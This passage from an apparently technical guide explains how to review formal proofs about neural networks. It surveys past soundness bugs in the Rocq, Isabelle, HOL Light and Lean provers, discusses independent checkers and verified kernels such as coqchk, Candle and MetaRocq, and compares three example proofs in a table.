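The tests described earlier for specifications also work on a finished proof, and most need only the files and a few minutes. For example, the robustness proof for the two-neuron network should fail when the reviewer changes ε from 0.1 to 0.25. If it still succeeds, the build may be using an old compiled file, or ε may not appear in the theorem where the reviewer thinks it does.

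Another test is to evaluate the formal network at one concrete input and run the deployed network on the same input. At (0.9, 1.1), the two scores should be 0.7 and 0.2. Large differences between their outputs suggest the wrong weights or a different order of inputs.

The reviewer can also check for contradictory hypotheses by using a hammer to try to prove "false" from them. A failed search doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent, so an example that satisfies them all is better evidence.

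### How often kernels have been wrong

All three systems have had versions in which a user could prove a contradiction. Rocq's developers list its critical bugs in *critical-bugs.md*, which is 811 lines long in version 8.20. In 2020 the MetaCoq team, which works on verifying Rocq's kernel, put the average at about one critical bug a year.

Contributors to the forum thread *What do you think of axioms?* mention past bugs in universe polymorphism, primitive projections and `vm_compute`. Of these, `vm_compute` is the most relevant to neural networks because proofs by computation depend on it.

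Several more Rocq bugs became public in 2026, including one in the check that recursive definitions terminate. Rocq needs this check because a definition such as f(n) = f(n) + 1 would imply 0 = 1. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, when functions called each other, the kernel checked only each function's calls to itself to decide which arguments stayed the same. An argument could therefore grow undetected. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) records another flaw in the same check, which arises when a definition rewrites one type into another.

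OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) describes another bug involving universes. When a user switches off universe checking inside a module, it should come back on when the module ends, but part of the kernel kept it off. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that the Linux distribution Fedora closed the issue in October by moving to Rocq 9.3.0.

In Isabelle, the best-known case involved definitions that were circular in a way the system didn't detect. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described it in 2015, in outline as follows:

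> Let T be the type whose elements are True and c.
> Define c as "T has more than one element".

Isabelle once accepted two circular definitions that together gave a contradiction. One defined a type T whose elements are True and c, and the other defined c to be true exactly when T has more than one element. If c is true, T contains only True, so it has one element and c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle's developers have since closed this loophole.

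HOL Light's smaller kernel has a better record, but the kernel depends on OCaml, the language it runs in. Older versions of OCaml allowed programs to change strings in place. HOL Light stores the names of constants as strings, so a program could rename a constant inside a theorem that had already been proved.

The clearest cases of AI finding such bugs come from Lean. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a release on 22 July fixed it (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had easier ways to cheat. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture mentioned at the start appeared three days later. It contained no placeholder for a missing proof, so a text search for one would have found nothing. skybrian quotes the developers, who trace the false disproof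 to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a third case, also found with GPT-5.6. Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside a very short "proof" of the theorem. The proof relied on compiled code, and the bug was in Lean's low-level function for cutting up strings, not in the kernel. Listing the proof's axioms showed that it relied on compiled code, so a reviewer who followed the third step would have caught the problem. Isabelle's `eval` carries the same kind of risk and leaves the same kind of trace.

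### Independent checkers and verified kernels

A second checker helps most when it shares little with the first. The program coqchk rereads Rocq's compiled files in a new process, without any plugins that were running when the author built the proof. It is easy to run and catches the "Inline" problem. But it shares much of its code with the kernel, so a bug in the termination check could affect both.

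Before a separate checker could recheck their proofs, Isabelle and HOL Light would have to record the proof steps that they normally discard. In a discussion about circular reasoning in multithreaded Isabelle, Makarius outlined a fully independent checker for higher-order logic, written by different people and run on a different implementation of the programming language. A first step would be to export Isabelle proofs to OpenTheory, a format for sharing proofs between systems of this family. Such a checker couldn't recheck a result from `eval`, because `eval` is an oracle and leaves no steps to record. In the same discussion, Paulson argued for proofs that a mathematician can read without a computer. This is realistic for the induction proving that the car stays on the road, but not for a calculation with thousands of weights.

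Another approach is to prove the kernel correct. Candle is a clone of HOL Light. Its developers proved in the related system HOL4 that every theorem Candle produces follows from the axioms of higher-order logic. Their proof covers the machine code that runs, so it also rules out tricks like the one with strings. Candle uses CakeML, a verified dialect of ML, instead of OCaml, so some HOL Light files need changes before they will run.

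MetaCoq, now called MetaRocq, includes a type checker for the core of Rocq's logic, written and verified in Rocq. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so the developers assume that calculations in the logic always terminate. The checker leaves out Rocq's module system, where the "Inline" bug occurred.

For most proofs about networks, a reviewer should use a recent release of the prover, run coqchk where it applies, and spend the remaining time checking the theorem statement and the weights. A verified kernel would be more useful if the proof came from an untrusted source or from an AI agent that had searched for hours.

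### Three proofs compared

The table applies the procedure to three proofs from earlier sections. For the line classifier, it uses the version that stores weights as lists.

| Proof | What the machine checked | What was assumed | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line classifier in Isabelle | Four lines keep their class under small noise, and exactly one output is 1 for every input | Exact arithmetic, and compiled code for some facts about the imported network | That the importer reproduced every weight exactly, and that images without a line tolerate the same noise |
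| Drug dosing in Rocq | If the network satisfies ψ, the modelled concentration never exceeds the limit | Marabou's answer, Vehicle's translation, and a one-compartment model with constant rates | That the model and its rates fit a real patient, and that the device treats the infection |
| Marabou queries in Imandra | 456 queries have no solution, by a checker that Imandra proved correct | Marabou's equations and its ranges for the internal variables | That the equations match the network file, and that each query expresses the intended property |
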